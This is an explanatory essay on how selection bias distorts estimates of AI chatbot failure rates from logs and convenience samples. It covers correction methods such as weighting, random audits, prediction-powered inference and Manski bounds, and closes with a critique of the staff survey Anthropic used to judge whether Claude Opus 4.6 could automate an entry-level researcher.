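In a hypothetical example, customers have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, and the developer logs one million of them. The chatbot fails in 1 in 1,000 conversations, or 100,000 in total. Conversations with a failure are half as likely as others to be logged, perhaps because annoyed users delete them.

A random million conversations would contain about 1,000 failures, but the log contains about 500, a rate of 1 in 2,000. An analyst who treated the log as a random sample would calculate a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,190 to 1 in 1,830, well below the true rate of 1 in 1,000.

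The error is −0.0005, √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95 and σ is 0.0316, so ρ is −0.0005/(9.95 × 0.0316), or about −0.0016. The effective sample size is about 4,000. A random sample of 4,000 conversations would contain four failures on average, give or take two, so its estimate would typically be off by half the true rate, which is the same size as the log's error.

Logging more conversations doesn't help if those with failures are still half as likely as others to reach the log. With two million records, the log still shows a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 and is still only about as informative as 4,000 random conversations, but the analyst's interval becomes about 30% narrower. The correlation ρ moves from −0.0016 to −0.0023, which cancels the benefit of logging a larger fraction of conversations. A change in ρ therefore doesn't prove that the selection mechanism has changed, and a developer can't assume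 that ρ from a small log will stay the same in a larger one.

### Why a tiny correlation matters for rare failures

In most research, a correlation of −0.0016 would be negligible. If half of all conversations had some outcome, that correlation in a 1% sample would lower the estimate from 50% to 49.2%. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same correlation would halve the estimate.

This is because a rare outcome restricts the values ρ can take. Meng gives the limits for yes-or-no outcomes. In a 1% sample with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ρ can't go below −0.0032, and it reaches that value only when the sample contains no failures. In the invented log, ρ is half that limit. The table shows 1% samples in which units with the outcome are half as likely to be selected as those without it.

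| True rate | Rate in the sample | Correlation | Lowest possible correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 | −0.034 | −0.10 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 19 | −0.016 | −0.034 | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | −0.0016 | −0.0032 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | −0.00016 | −0.00032 | 400,000 |

The correlation approaches zero down the table, although the selection is equally strong in every row. The growing effective sample sizes aren't reassuring either, because rarer outcomes need larger samples. In every row, a random sample of the effective size would contain only four or five cases.

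Few people have any intuition about a correlation of −0.0016, so for rare failures it is easier to think about the relative chance of selection, which is the chance that a failing conversation enters the sample divided by the chance that a non-failing one does. The rate in the sample is roughly the true rate multiplied by this ratio. People who know a product can argue about whether the ratio is closer to a half or a tenth.

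### The vaccination surveys

Calculating ρ requires the true population average, which is rarely available. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception because governments counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared survey estimates with official figures for first-dose uptake among American adults between January and May 2021.

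A survey run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 per wave, and an Axios-Ipsos poll had about 1,000. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding in Internet-Based Epidemiology* cites a comparison in which these surveys overestimated uptake by 17, 14 and 5 percentage points respectively, so the smallest was the most accurate. Since σ can't exceed 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome, errors of these sizes are typical of random samples of at most 9, 13 and 100 people.

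The Facebook survey invited a random sample of the site's active users each day. But it excluded people who weren't active users, and those invited could decline.

The two large surveys also ranked the states by vaccination rate. In late March 2021, their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.21 with the official ranking. If two surveys both have selection bias, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because similar selection can produce similar errors.

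Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, wrote *Big data, big problems* (2021) in reply to a preprint of the paper, which had put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose. They had designed theirs to detect sudden local rises in symptoms, which requires many responses from each area every day. A steady bias matters little for this purpose, because it cancels when one week's figure is subtracted from the next.

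They support this with a different measure of the survey's value, the size of the random sample that would rank the states as accurately. That size was nearly 4,000 people on 27 March, one of the survey's worst dates, and between 15,000 and 20,000 by summer. The survey's rank correlation with official figures had reached 0.8 by early May, while the data defect correlation was getting worse. They also point out that Meng's formula attributes every error to selection, although some respondents may have given wrong answers about their vaccinations.

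*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) tested both positions using the Facebook survey's data from the United States and India. For the vaccination rate, the median effective sample size was 15 in the United States and 2 in India. For the weekly change in that rate, it was 10,113 in the United States and 1,922 in India. The survey also estimated the gap between American men and women much better than the overall rate, with an effective sample size of about 2,000, though it understated the gap.

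Selection can also distort trends. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The median error that Yang and colleagues report for the weekly change in the United States was only 0.7 points, but 13 consecutive errors of that size in the same direction would add up to about 9 points. A slowly growing bias can therefore be harmless when comparing one week with the next but serious when comparing February with May.

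Selection can also distort the trend in a developer's log of failures. For rare failures, selection multiplies the failure rate. Suppose failing conversations are always half as likely as others to reach the log. If an update cuts the true rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the logged rate will fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. The log shows the correct ratio but half the true difference. Now suppose the update leaves the true rate at 1 in 1,000 but adds a prominent delete button, which makes failing conversations a quarter as likely as others to reach the log. The log will show the same fall. Before using a log to track a trend, the developer has to check whether anything that affects selection has changed along with the model.

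### Selected ratings in the PRISM conversations

In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) simulated selection bias using PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 21 AI models in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 1 to 100. In each turn, participants rated several responses and chose one. Because every response has a rating, the researchers could treat the dataset as a complete population and compare any sample with it.

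The researchers drew samples in which responses that participants had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as those they had chosen, then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. They made estimates for 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type, and repeated the sampling 100 times. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1, so selection pulled the estimates down. With 5% of responses labelled, the data defect correlation was only about 0.03 in size.

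The bias persisted as the number of labelled responses grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. If 40% of all responses were chosen ones, for example, this selection would lower the average rating by nearly 4 points, whatever the sample size. In the paper's random samples, the typical error for a group was 2.5 points with 10% of responses labelled and 1.7 points with 20%. Intervals based on those errors would extend about 5 points either side of the estimate with 10% labelled and 3.3 points with 20%. A bias of nearly 4 points is within the wider margin but exceeds the narrower one, so doubling the labels would make the interval more likely to miss the true average.

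Using an AI model to predict the missing ratings would not remove the bias. The standard method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses the labelled responses to correct the predictions, so if those responses are biased, the correction is too. The AI judge that the researchers used elsewhere in their study would have had trouble detecting the bias, because its scores differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' ratings differed by about 28.

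The researchers set the strength of the selection themselves, so the simulation can't show how strong selection is in any real product. But they chose it to produce a bias similar to that of a typical online survey panel of volunteers. The direction of the selection is also realistic for some reviews of deployed systems, where a complaint or an automatic flag often determines which conversations a human grader sees.

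### Reasoning about the direction of the bias

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because every unit in it has R equal to 1 and there are no units that stayed out to compare them with. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, a review of methods for such samples, that estimating ρ takes outside information or assumptions. Random audits and weighting can supply some of what is missing, but even without them we may be able to tell whether ρ is positive or negative.

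For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a conversation contains a failure, the sign of ρ depends only on whether conversations with a failure are more or less likely to enter the sample than those without one. If they are more likely to enter, ρ is positive and the sample overstates the failure rate; if less likely, it understates the rate.

The direction of the bias matters because most safety claims are one-sided. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 200 conversations (0.5%). It picks 5,000 conversations at random from those that customers flagged and finds dangerous advice in ten, which gives an exact upper limit of 0.37%. If customers are at least as likely to flag a conversation with dangerous advice as one without it, the rate among all conversations is no higher than the rate among flagged ones. The count then supports the claim, even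 though the size of the bias is unknown. It doesn't provide an estimate of the true rate, which could be a hundred times lower than the rate among flagged conversations. To support a claim that a failure happens at least a certain percentage of the time, the company would need a sample that understates the rate.

The sign of ρ depends on the kind of failure. Customers will probably flag a conversation in which the chatbot insults them. A customer who receives confident but wrong advice about a medicine may believe it and flag nothing, so ρ could be negative if the company is counting that kind of failure. An argument about the direction of the bias therefore has to name the failure and explain how people would notice it.

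When selection has several stages, the relative chances multiply, if each is measured among the units that passed the earlier stages. Suppose failing conversations are twice as likely as others to be flagged, but once flagged are only 40% as likely to remain in storage until a reviewer opens them. The product is 0.8, so the rate of a rare failure in the reviewed sample is about four-fifths of the true rate, even though flagging, the most visible stage, favours failures. If the stages bias the sample in opposite directions and nobody knows which effect is stronger, the direction of the overall bias is unknown.

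Past samples with a known error can also provide evidence about the sign. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compares the 2016 and 2024 editions of the survey Meng used. Among confirmed voters, the average correlation for Trump's support was −0.0030 in 2024, compared with the −0.0045 Meng reported for 2016, so the sign and rough size persisted for eight years. Correcting the raw 2024 state estimates with the 2016 correlations reduced their typical error from 13 points to 5. Some of that improvement may come from turnout, because the raw estimates included people who did not vote. Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in later elections, especially if the survey changes how it selects people.

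In Germany, the direction of the error in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination changed within months. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of people aged 18 to 59 with official figures. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, but most of the 34 overestimated it, some by a wide margin. An analyst who corrected autumn surveys for the underestimate found in spring would usually have made the estimates worse.

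## Correcting the sample and bounding what correction cannot reach

Chooi could correct the 2024 survey because the 2016 edition had a known error. Few developers have a known error to work from, so they must correct a sample with other outside information, such as the languages their customers write in. Every such correction replaces random selection with an assumption that may be false. Random audits need the weakest assumptions, but they cover only the records a developer holds. For users missing from those records, the developer can at least calculate how different they would have to be for its claim to fail.

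### Post-stratification

Suppose 90% of the conversations in a chatbot's log are in English, with a failure rate of 0.05%, and 10% are in other languages, with a failure rate of 0.4%. The rate in the whole log is 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 0.4%, or 0.085%. The developer expects an even split between English and other languages after a planned worldwide launch. *Post-stratification* keeps the rate in each group but replaces the sample's shares with those of the target population. The estimate becomes 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 0.4%, or 0.225%.

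Post-stratification assumes that, within each language group, the logged conversations fail as often as those in the target population. That may be wrong if, for instance, current users who write in other languages are mostly bilingual professionals who switch to English when the chatbot struggles. If the rate in other languages is 0.8% after the launch, the overall rate will be 0.425%, and post-stratification will have closed less than half of the gap.

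Reweighting also reduces precision. If the log contains 20,000 conversations, these rates correspond to nine failures in English and eight in other languages. After reweighting, the eight non-English failures account for 89% of the estimate, and the margin of error grows from about 0.04 to 0.14 percentage points.

Using more traits makes the assumption easier to believe, but the groups soon become too small. Ten languages, 50 countries and three subscription plans make 1,500 groups, many of them empty. *Raking* avoids this by adjusting the weights until the sample matches the population on each trait separately. *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) explains that raking assumes the traits do not interact in their effect on the outcome. Raking could therefore miss a failure that occurs mainly when someone on the free plan writes in Thai.

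Another solution is *multilevel regression and post-stratification*, which estimates the rate in a small group partly from its own data and partly from a model fitted to all the groups. Elliott and Valliant describe its best-known success, a poll of nearly 350,000 Xbox players recruited 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. The players were mostly white and male, and their raw answers greatly overstated support for the Republican, Mitt Romney. The pollsters modelled voting from traits including party identification and 2008 vote, then took the size of each group from exit polls of over 100,000 voters. The corrected estimates were close to both the average of conventional polls and the election result.

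In simulations that Elliott and Valliant cite, some versions of this method smooth too much, which is a particular worry for rare failures. When a group has two failures in 200 conversations, it is hard to tell whether the group is dangerous or just unlucky, and the model will pull its estimated failure rate towards the average in either case.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

In a probability sample, a unit that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times. The chances in a convenience sample are unknown, but an analyst can estimate them with a *reference sample*, a probability sample that records the same traits but not necessarily the outcome.

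Suppose a company has a million customers, 10,000 of whom let it read their conversations. Of these, 1,000 are business customers, ten of whom experienced a failure, and 9,000 are private customers, 18 of whom did. The failure rate among customers who share is 0.28%. The company then draws 1,000 names at random from its full customer list and notes only the type of account. It finds 400 business customers, which implies about 400,000 in all, so roughly 1 in 400 business customers share. About 1 in 67 of the estimated 600,000 private customers do. Counting each business customer who shares 400 times and each private one 67 times gives about 5,200 failures among the million customers, or 0.52%.

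With one trait, this is another way to do post-stratification. If there are a dozen traits, the analyst can avoid dividing the sample into tiny groups by fitting a logistic regression that predicts each customer's chance of sharing from all the traits.

The method that Elliott and Valliant describe pools the two samples and weights sharers by odds, the number of reference customers per sharer. In the invented company, the odds are 0.4 among business customers and 0.067 among private ones, so a business customer correctly counts six times as much as a private one. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) shows that it is wrong to treat the proportion of sharers in the pool as the chance of selection. Sharers make up 1,000 of the 1,400 business customers in the pool (71%) and 9,000 of the 9,600 private ones (94%). Weighting by the inverse of those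 proportions would make a business customer count only 1.3 times as much as a private one and give an estimate of 0.30%.

Chen and colleagues list three assumptions behind selection weighting:

- Among units with the same recorded traits, entering the sample is unrelated to the outcome.
- Every unit in the population has some chance of entering.
- Among units with the same traits, one unit's entry doesn't affect another's.

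Statisticians call selection of the first kind "ignorable", a term Chen and colleagues consider unfortunate because the analyst cannot ignore the selection. The second assumption fails if some customers have contracts that forbid logging. Weighting cannot correct for their absence because nobody in the sample represents them, so the correction requires separate information about them. Customers with a tiny chance of entering the sample cause a milder form of the same problem, since the few who do enter get enormous weights and can dominate the estimate.

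### Doubly robust estimation

An analyst can also model the outcome instead of the selection. The analyst fits an *outcome model* to the convenience sample to estimate how failures depend on the recorded traits, then uses it to predict a failure rate for each unit in the reference sample. This assumes that the same relation between traits and failures holds outside the convenience sample.

*Doubly robust estimation* combines an outcome model with selection weights:

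estimate = average prediction over the population + weighted average of (outcome − prediction) in the sample

The average prediction comes from the reference sample, and each weight in the last term is one divided by the estimated chance of selection. The estimate approaches the true rate as the samples grow if either the prediction model or the selection model is right.

The invented company shows why. Suppose the analyst has a poor outcome model, which predicts a failure rate of 0.28% for every customer. Business customers in the sample fail 0.72 percentage points more often than predicted, and private customers 0.08 points less often. With correct weights, these errors average +0.24 points, which added to 0.28% gives 0.52%, as before. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right but the analyst weights all customers equally. The predictions average 0.52% over the reference sample, and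 the errors average zero within each type of customer, so the wrong weights don't change the estimate. An analyst who uses both the poor model and equal weights gets 0.28% again.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with a population of 20,000 and four traits that affected both selection and outcome. The unweighted average was about 28% too high. Selection weighting came within 0.5% of the truth when its model included all four traits, but was about 24.5% too high when the model left out one important trait. The outcome model was about as inaccurate without that trait. The doubly robust estimate was within 0.2% as long as one of the two models included it.

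The simulation doesn't include a case where both models omit the trait, which is what happens when nobody recorded it. Double robustness protects against using the recorded traits badly, but not against a trait missing from the data.

### Why these methods fail when intent drives selection

For AI systems, the missing trait is often the user's intent. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users want help with something harmful, and the chatbot gives it to 20% of them. It fails 0.1% of its other users, so its overall failure rate is 0.30%. Half of the ordinary users agree to share their conversations, but only 5% of those with harmful intent do, so the failure rate among users who share is 0.12%.

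If harmful intent and willingness to share are each equally common in every country, language and age group, the rate among those who share is 0.12% in every group. Reweighting the groups can't change that rate, so post-stratification, selection weighting and doubly robust estimation will all give 0.12%.

Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. Chen and colleagues applied selection weighting, an outcome model and the doubly robust estimator to nine opt-in surveys with 9,301 respondents. The three methods gave very similar results, which they took as a sign that the models fitted reasonably well. But when they added more traits from a US government survey, including whether people did volunteer work, the estimated shares of Americans who take part in school groups and service organisations fell sharply. People who volunteer for surveys probably volunteer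 for other things too, and the eight demographic traits in the first analysis had not captured this.

An analyst usually can't test for such a trait without outcomes for units outside the sample, and Elliott and Valliant call verification impossible in most applications. Recording more informative traits in advance helps more than using a better formula. A developer could record an account's age or past suspensions for abuse, since both may be related to intent.

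### Pew's comparisons of opt-in and random samples

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly measured how well corrections work by comparing surveys with reliable government figures. Its 2018 report *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tested many weighting procedures on opt-in surveys, whose respondents volunteer online, with sample sizes of up to 8,000. The average bias across 24 benchmarks was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, and even the best procedure removed only about 30% of it, leaving at least 6 points.

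More elaborate methods helped little. Pew Research Center reports that weighting by the estimated chance of selection was never more effective than raking. Matching each respondent to a similar person in a reference sample did worse than raking until the starting sample reached 3,500, and with larger samples it did better by at most 0.3 points. The choice of traits used for weighting may matter more. In an earlier comparison of nine opt-in samples, the one with the lowest bias had been weighted on political views and internet use as well as basic demographics, though its vendor also used a more complex procedure.

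*Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) compared three opt-in samples with three panels that Pew and other organisations had recruited from random samples of home addresses. Each had about 5,000 respondents, and all six received the same weighting. Across 28 benchmarks, the average error was 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the panels. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, the opt-in samples were off by an average of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults, while the panels were off by 3.6 for both groups.

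Much of the opt-in error seems to come from false answers. About 8% of opt-in respondents, and 15% of those under 30, answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the panels. Weighting cannot fix this. If a survey has too few young adults, giving more weight to those it has also gives more weight to the ones who answer carelessly. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for combining surveys assume the answers are accurate. Weighting a chatbot's user ratings relies on the same assumption, though some ratings come from people who click "thumbs up" on everything.

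The panels did worse on voter turnout. All three overestimated it by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples were within one point, probably because people who join panels are unusually civic-minded. Mercer and Lau caution that other benchmarks or another weighting scheme could give different results. Their benchmarks cover topics such as jobs and government benefits, so the figures don't predict how far weighting would correct a chatbot's failure rate. But they are a reason not to assume, without evidence, that weighting has removed most of the bias.

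### Random audits

A developer that already holds the records can set the chances of selection itself instead of estimating them. In a *random audit*, it draws records at random and has people examine them.

Suppose a company holds one million conversations, of which an automatic filter has flagged 10,000. Reviewers find 100 failures in 500 randomly chosen flagged conversations and one failure in 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged ones. That is a failure rate of 6.7% in the reviewed sample, which is far too high as an estimate for all one million conversations because flagged conversations make up a third of the sample but only 1% of the total.

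The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* corrects for this by dividing each outcome by the unit's known chance of selection. A flagged conversation had a 1 in 20 chance of review, so each of the 100 failures counts 20 times, making 2,000. An unflagged conversation had a 1 in 990 chance, so the single failure counts 990 times. The total is 2,990 failures in a million conversations, or about 0.30%.

That single unflagged failure accounts for a third of the estimate. If the reviewers had found none, the estimate would have been 0.20%, and if they had found two, 0.40%. The exact 95% interval for one failure in 1,000 is 0.0025% to 0.56%. If the company treats the flagged part's 2,000 failures as exact, the rate for the whole log could be from 0.20% to 0.75%. The audit would support a claim that fewer than 1% of logged conversations contain a failure, but not that fewer than 0.5% do.

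The flags still make the audit more efficient. A simple random sample of 1,500 conversations would have a typical error of about 0.14 points, compared with 0.10 for the audit. The company could reduce the audit's error to 0.09 by reviewing about 170 flagged conversations and 1,330 unflagged ones, because most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. This is Neyman's stratified random sampling, with flagged and unflagged conversations as the strata. A poor filter would not bias the estimate, because the company never assumes that unflagged conversations are safe.

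Such audits are practical on a large scale. Kawano and colleagues, who ran the PRISM simulation, cite a system at the image-sharing company Pinterest that uses daily random samples to estimate how much content violates its policies. A small random sample can also make a large convenience sample more useful. *On valid descriptive inference from non-probability sample* (2019) argues that probability sampling may still be necessary in some situations but can take far fewer resources when a large non-probability sample is available.

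An audit depends on reviewers recognising failures and on the company examining every conversation it samples. Its result applies only to the log, not to conversations that users deleted or never allowed the company to store.

### Prediction-powered inference

Human review is expensive, so a company may have an AI model grade the whole log and ask people to check a sample of the grades. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two:

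estimate = average AI grade over all records + average of (human grade − AI grade) over a random sample

Suppose an AI grader marks 8% of a million conversations as unhelpful. People review 1,000 at random and mark 60, while the AI grader marks 78 of the same 1,000. The grader therefore overstates the rate by 1.8 points in the sample, and the corrected estimate is 8% − 1.8%, or 6.2%. If people and the grader disagree on 30 conversations, the margin of error is about 1.1 points. The human grades alone would give 6%, with a margin of 1.5 points. Adding the AI grades narrows the margin about as much as having people review another 900 conversations would.

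Kawano and colleagues point out that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the *difference estimator*. It has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, except that the company knows the chances of selection instead of estimating them. A bad AI grader therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't make it unsound, because the human sample measures the grader's average error. Analysts often refine the estimate by multiplying the AI grades by a factor that is fitted to the data and falls towards zero when those grades don't help predict the human ones.

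The correction depends on how the company chose the records for human review. Suppose people instead grade 1,000 conversations that customers complained about and mark 300 as unhelpful, while the AI grader marks 200 of them. The correction is now +10 points, and the estimate becomes 18%, about three times the true rate. The grader misses many problems in conversations that provoke complaints but overcounts them elsewhere. To remove the bias, the company would need to know or model each record's chance of receiving a human grade, and modeling it brings back the assumptions of selection weighting.

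### Bounds and tipping points

A developer who cannot sample the missing users can still calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose 40% of users opt in to sharing their data, and the chatbot fails 0.1% of them at least once in a year. The overall rate is then between 0.04% (0.4 × 0.1%), if the chatbot fails none of the other 60%, and 60.04%, if it fails all of them. These limits are called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski. They assume nothing about the missing users, and their width always equals the missing share, here 60 percentage points, so a larger sample doesn't narrow them unless a larger share of users opts in.

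Such wide bounds are rarely useful by themselves, but they show how much of any narrower range comes from assumptions. The developer can add those assumptions one at a time. If it has reason to think that users who opt out experience failures at least as often as those who opt in, the lower bound rises from 0.04% to 0.1%. If it can also justify assuming that they experience failures at most three times as often, the upper bound falls to 0.22% (0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 0.3%).

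A *tipping-point analysis* finds the assumption at which the conclusion would change. Suppose the developer claims an overall failure rate below 0.5%. The claim fails only if the users who opted out bring the total from 0.04% to at least 0.5%. Because they make up 60% of users, their failure rate would have to be at least 0.46%/0.6, or about 0.77%, which is about 7.7 times the observed rate. The table repeats the calculation for other opt-in shares, keeping the failure rate among users who opt in at 0.1%.

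| Users who opt in | Manski bounds on the overall rate | Rate among the others at which the overall rate reaches 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09% to 10.09% | 4.1% (41 times the observed rate) |
| 70% | 0.07% to 30.07% | 1.4% (14 times) |
| 40% | 0.04% to 60.04% | 0.77% (7.7 times) |
| 10% | 0.01% to 90.01% | 0.54% (5.4 times) |

Sampling error makes the claim more fragile. If the 0.1% comes from 40 failures among 40,000 users, the exact upper limit is 0.136%. Using that limit lowers the tipping point from 7.7 to about 5.5 times the rate among users who opt in.

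The calculation doesn't show whether a ratio of 7.7 is plausible. A developer can judge that partly by comparing groups within the data. In the log used for post-stratification, non-English conversations failed eight times as often as English ones, so a developer with such a log would have little reason to dismiss 7.7 as implausible. A developer can also describe what the missing users would have to be like. They would reach the tipping point if about 1 in 30 had harmful intent and the chatbot helped a fifth of those, while failing the rest at the observed 0.1%. People who know the product can argue about that description more easily than about a ratio.

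Elliott and Valliant see a need for further research on methods for testing how sensitive results are to unrecorded traits. Even the simple arithmetic above is worth publishing, because readers who disagree with the developer about the missing users can put in their own figure.

### Probability samples or models fit for their purpose

Survey statisticians disagree about when a corrected convenience sample is good enough. Those who take the *design-based* approach, as Neyman did, base statements of accuracy on how the sample was drawn, while those who take the *model-based* approach base them on a model of the outcome or of the selection.

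Kawano and colleagues favour the design-based approach to AI evaluation. They generally recommend building on a probability sample, because the labelled records alone can't show whether a correction succeeded. They also cite a comparison of methods for estimating an AI model's full benchmark score from a subset of the questions. Several of these methods use earlier models' results to choose the questions or predict the full score. When the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones, none of them consistently beat the average score on a random subset. The relationship that the predictions relied on had changed, which is a constant risk with AI systems because developers replace them so often.

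For the 2015 British election, pollsters weighted their samples by age, sex, region, social grade and working status. An inquiry into why the polls were wrong considered eight explanations and, according to Elliott and Valliant, blamed unrepresentative samples that the adjustments had failed to correct.

Defenders of models reply that real surveys rarely meet the design-based ideal. Response rates in Pew's typical telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, and Elliott and Valliant doubt that a sample with such a low response rate should still be called a probability sample. Mercer and Lau acknowledge that even when a panel is recruited at random, nobody knows the chance that a selected person will join. YouGov, which has a commercial interest in opt-in surveys, called Pew's own panel a "so-called 'probability panel'" while praising the design of Pew's 2016 comparison. Defenders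 of models argue that if both kinds of survey depend on models, the useful comparison is between their errors. In Pew's tests, the random panels had smaller errors, except on turnout.

In a 2017 presentation, Andrew Mercer of Pew compared convenience samples with observational studies, which also lack randomisation and face the same threats to their conclusions. Economists and epidemiologists accept such studies while stating their limits. The comparison is fair, but randomised trials have overturned some observational findings in those fields, so it supports using convenience samples with caution more than trusting them.

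The standard of *fitness for purpose*, under which the accuracy a sample needs depends on its use, lies between these positions. The American Association for Public Opinion Research moved in this direction. Its 2010 task force advised researchers against using online opt-in panels when they need accurate estimates of population values, while its 2013 task force accepted that such inferences can be valid but warned that their assumptions are hard to check. Elliott and Valliant note that people mostly cite fitness for purpose in defence of convenience samples, because speed and low cost count as merits under it. Their own conclusion is stricter: when a critical decision depends on an average or a rate, researchers should avoid convenience samples unless they are reasonably certain that the recorded traits account for how the sample was selected.

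In *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample*, Nandram and Rao (2023) call probability sampling the gold standard but point out that a small random sample gives imprecise estimates. They favour supplementing it with a larger convenience sample, given less weight so that the biased data don't dominate. If the random sample is large, they see no use for the convenience sample.

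By the stricter standard, a developer has little excuse for relying on a model for its own logged records, because it can audit a random sample of them with modest effort. It does need a model, or a bound, for users who opted out and for people who will use the product next year. The Xbox poll is an encouraging precedent only if the developer has equally good information. The pollsters knew which party each player identified with and how that player had voted four years earlier. Developers rarely know anything about a new user that predicts misuse nearly as well as those facts predict a vote.

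## Judging internal user studies

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model would probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at the company after three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model memory, files and programs to run). The question came from Anthropic's safety policy, which set a threshold at "the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". Anthropic worries that a model past this threshold could speed up AI development so much that the company can no longer assess the risks in time.

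The survey mattered more than a poll of 16 people normally would because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out this ability, so those tests no longer gave useful evidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company relied mainly on the survey when it decided that the model fell short of the threshold. In the survey, "0 of 16 participants" thought the model could become such a replacement.

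### The five who first answered otherwise

At first, eleven people said that a replacement was unlikely within three months, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who gave the last two answers because several of them had been inconsistent. Some, for example, had also said that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

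This account is incomplete for one of the five. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that relied on the survey. Anthropic told METR that this person never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up, but "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the corrected result that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

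Anthropic had a good reason to query the answers that pointed to higher risk, because someone who says that a model can replace a researcher but also says it can't manage a week's work has probably misread the question. But it queried only those answers, and some of the other 11 people may have misread the question too. A one-sided check like this can lower the count of higher-risk answers but can't raise it. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 staff would say yes after careful thought and 70 would say no, but a tenth of each group ticks the wrong box. The first count is 34 yes answers, 27 of them intended. If the company checks only the yes answers, it ends with 27, although checking everyone would give 30.

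METR also points out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

### What the answers could mean

Even a careful yes or no would have carried little information because, according to METR, the lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 15 people had believed the chance was 40%, the result would have been the same, even though 40% is not very low. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

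The survey's wording was also slanted. The title mentioned "ASL 4", the level of safeguards at stake, and the opening lines told staff that their answers were a main input to the decision on that level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this framing could have nudged people towards understating the model's abilities, though it considers the issue minor.

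METR also rates the sample size as a minor issue, and considers the coarse answer scale and the respondents' judgement more serious. That ranking seems right. Asking 160 people the same question would have given a better estimate of how many staff tick "<50%", but no more information about the probability they had in mind.

METR's doubts about people's judgement come from a trial it ran in early 2025, in which developers overestimated by about 40 percentage points how much AI reduced their working time. If Anthropic's staff make the same error, Anthropic's result is more convincing, because a "no" is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who overrates AI. Nobody knows whether they do. Anthropic asked them to predict what three months of engineering would get out of a model they had only just begun to use, which takes a different skill from estimating time saved.

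### What 0 of 16 bounds

If Anthropic had drawn the 16 people at random from a large technical staff, and all 16 had said no, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of that staff who would say yes would be 17%. With only 15 answers, all no, the bound would be 18%. If the missing answer were a yes, it would be 26%. The original answers, with five yes out of 16, would give a two-sided 95% interval from 11% to 59%.

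These figures describe staff opinions, not the probability that the model qualifies. Whether three months of engineering would turn Opus 4.6 into a researcher is a fact about the model, so a company could still be wrong about it after polling every employee and getting no yes answers.

A likelihood ratio comes closer to what Anthropic needed. Anthropic had set no cut-off in advance, but it expected a model past the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its internal domains. Suppose each person had a 50% chance of noticing and saying so if the model was past the threshold, and would always say no if it wasn't. If the answers were independent, 16 noes would be 65,536 times as likely with a model below the threshold as with one past it.

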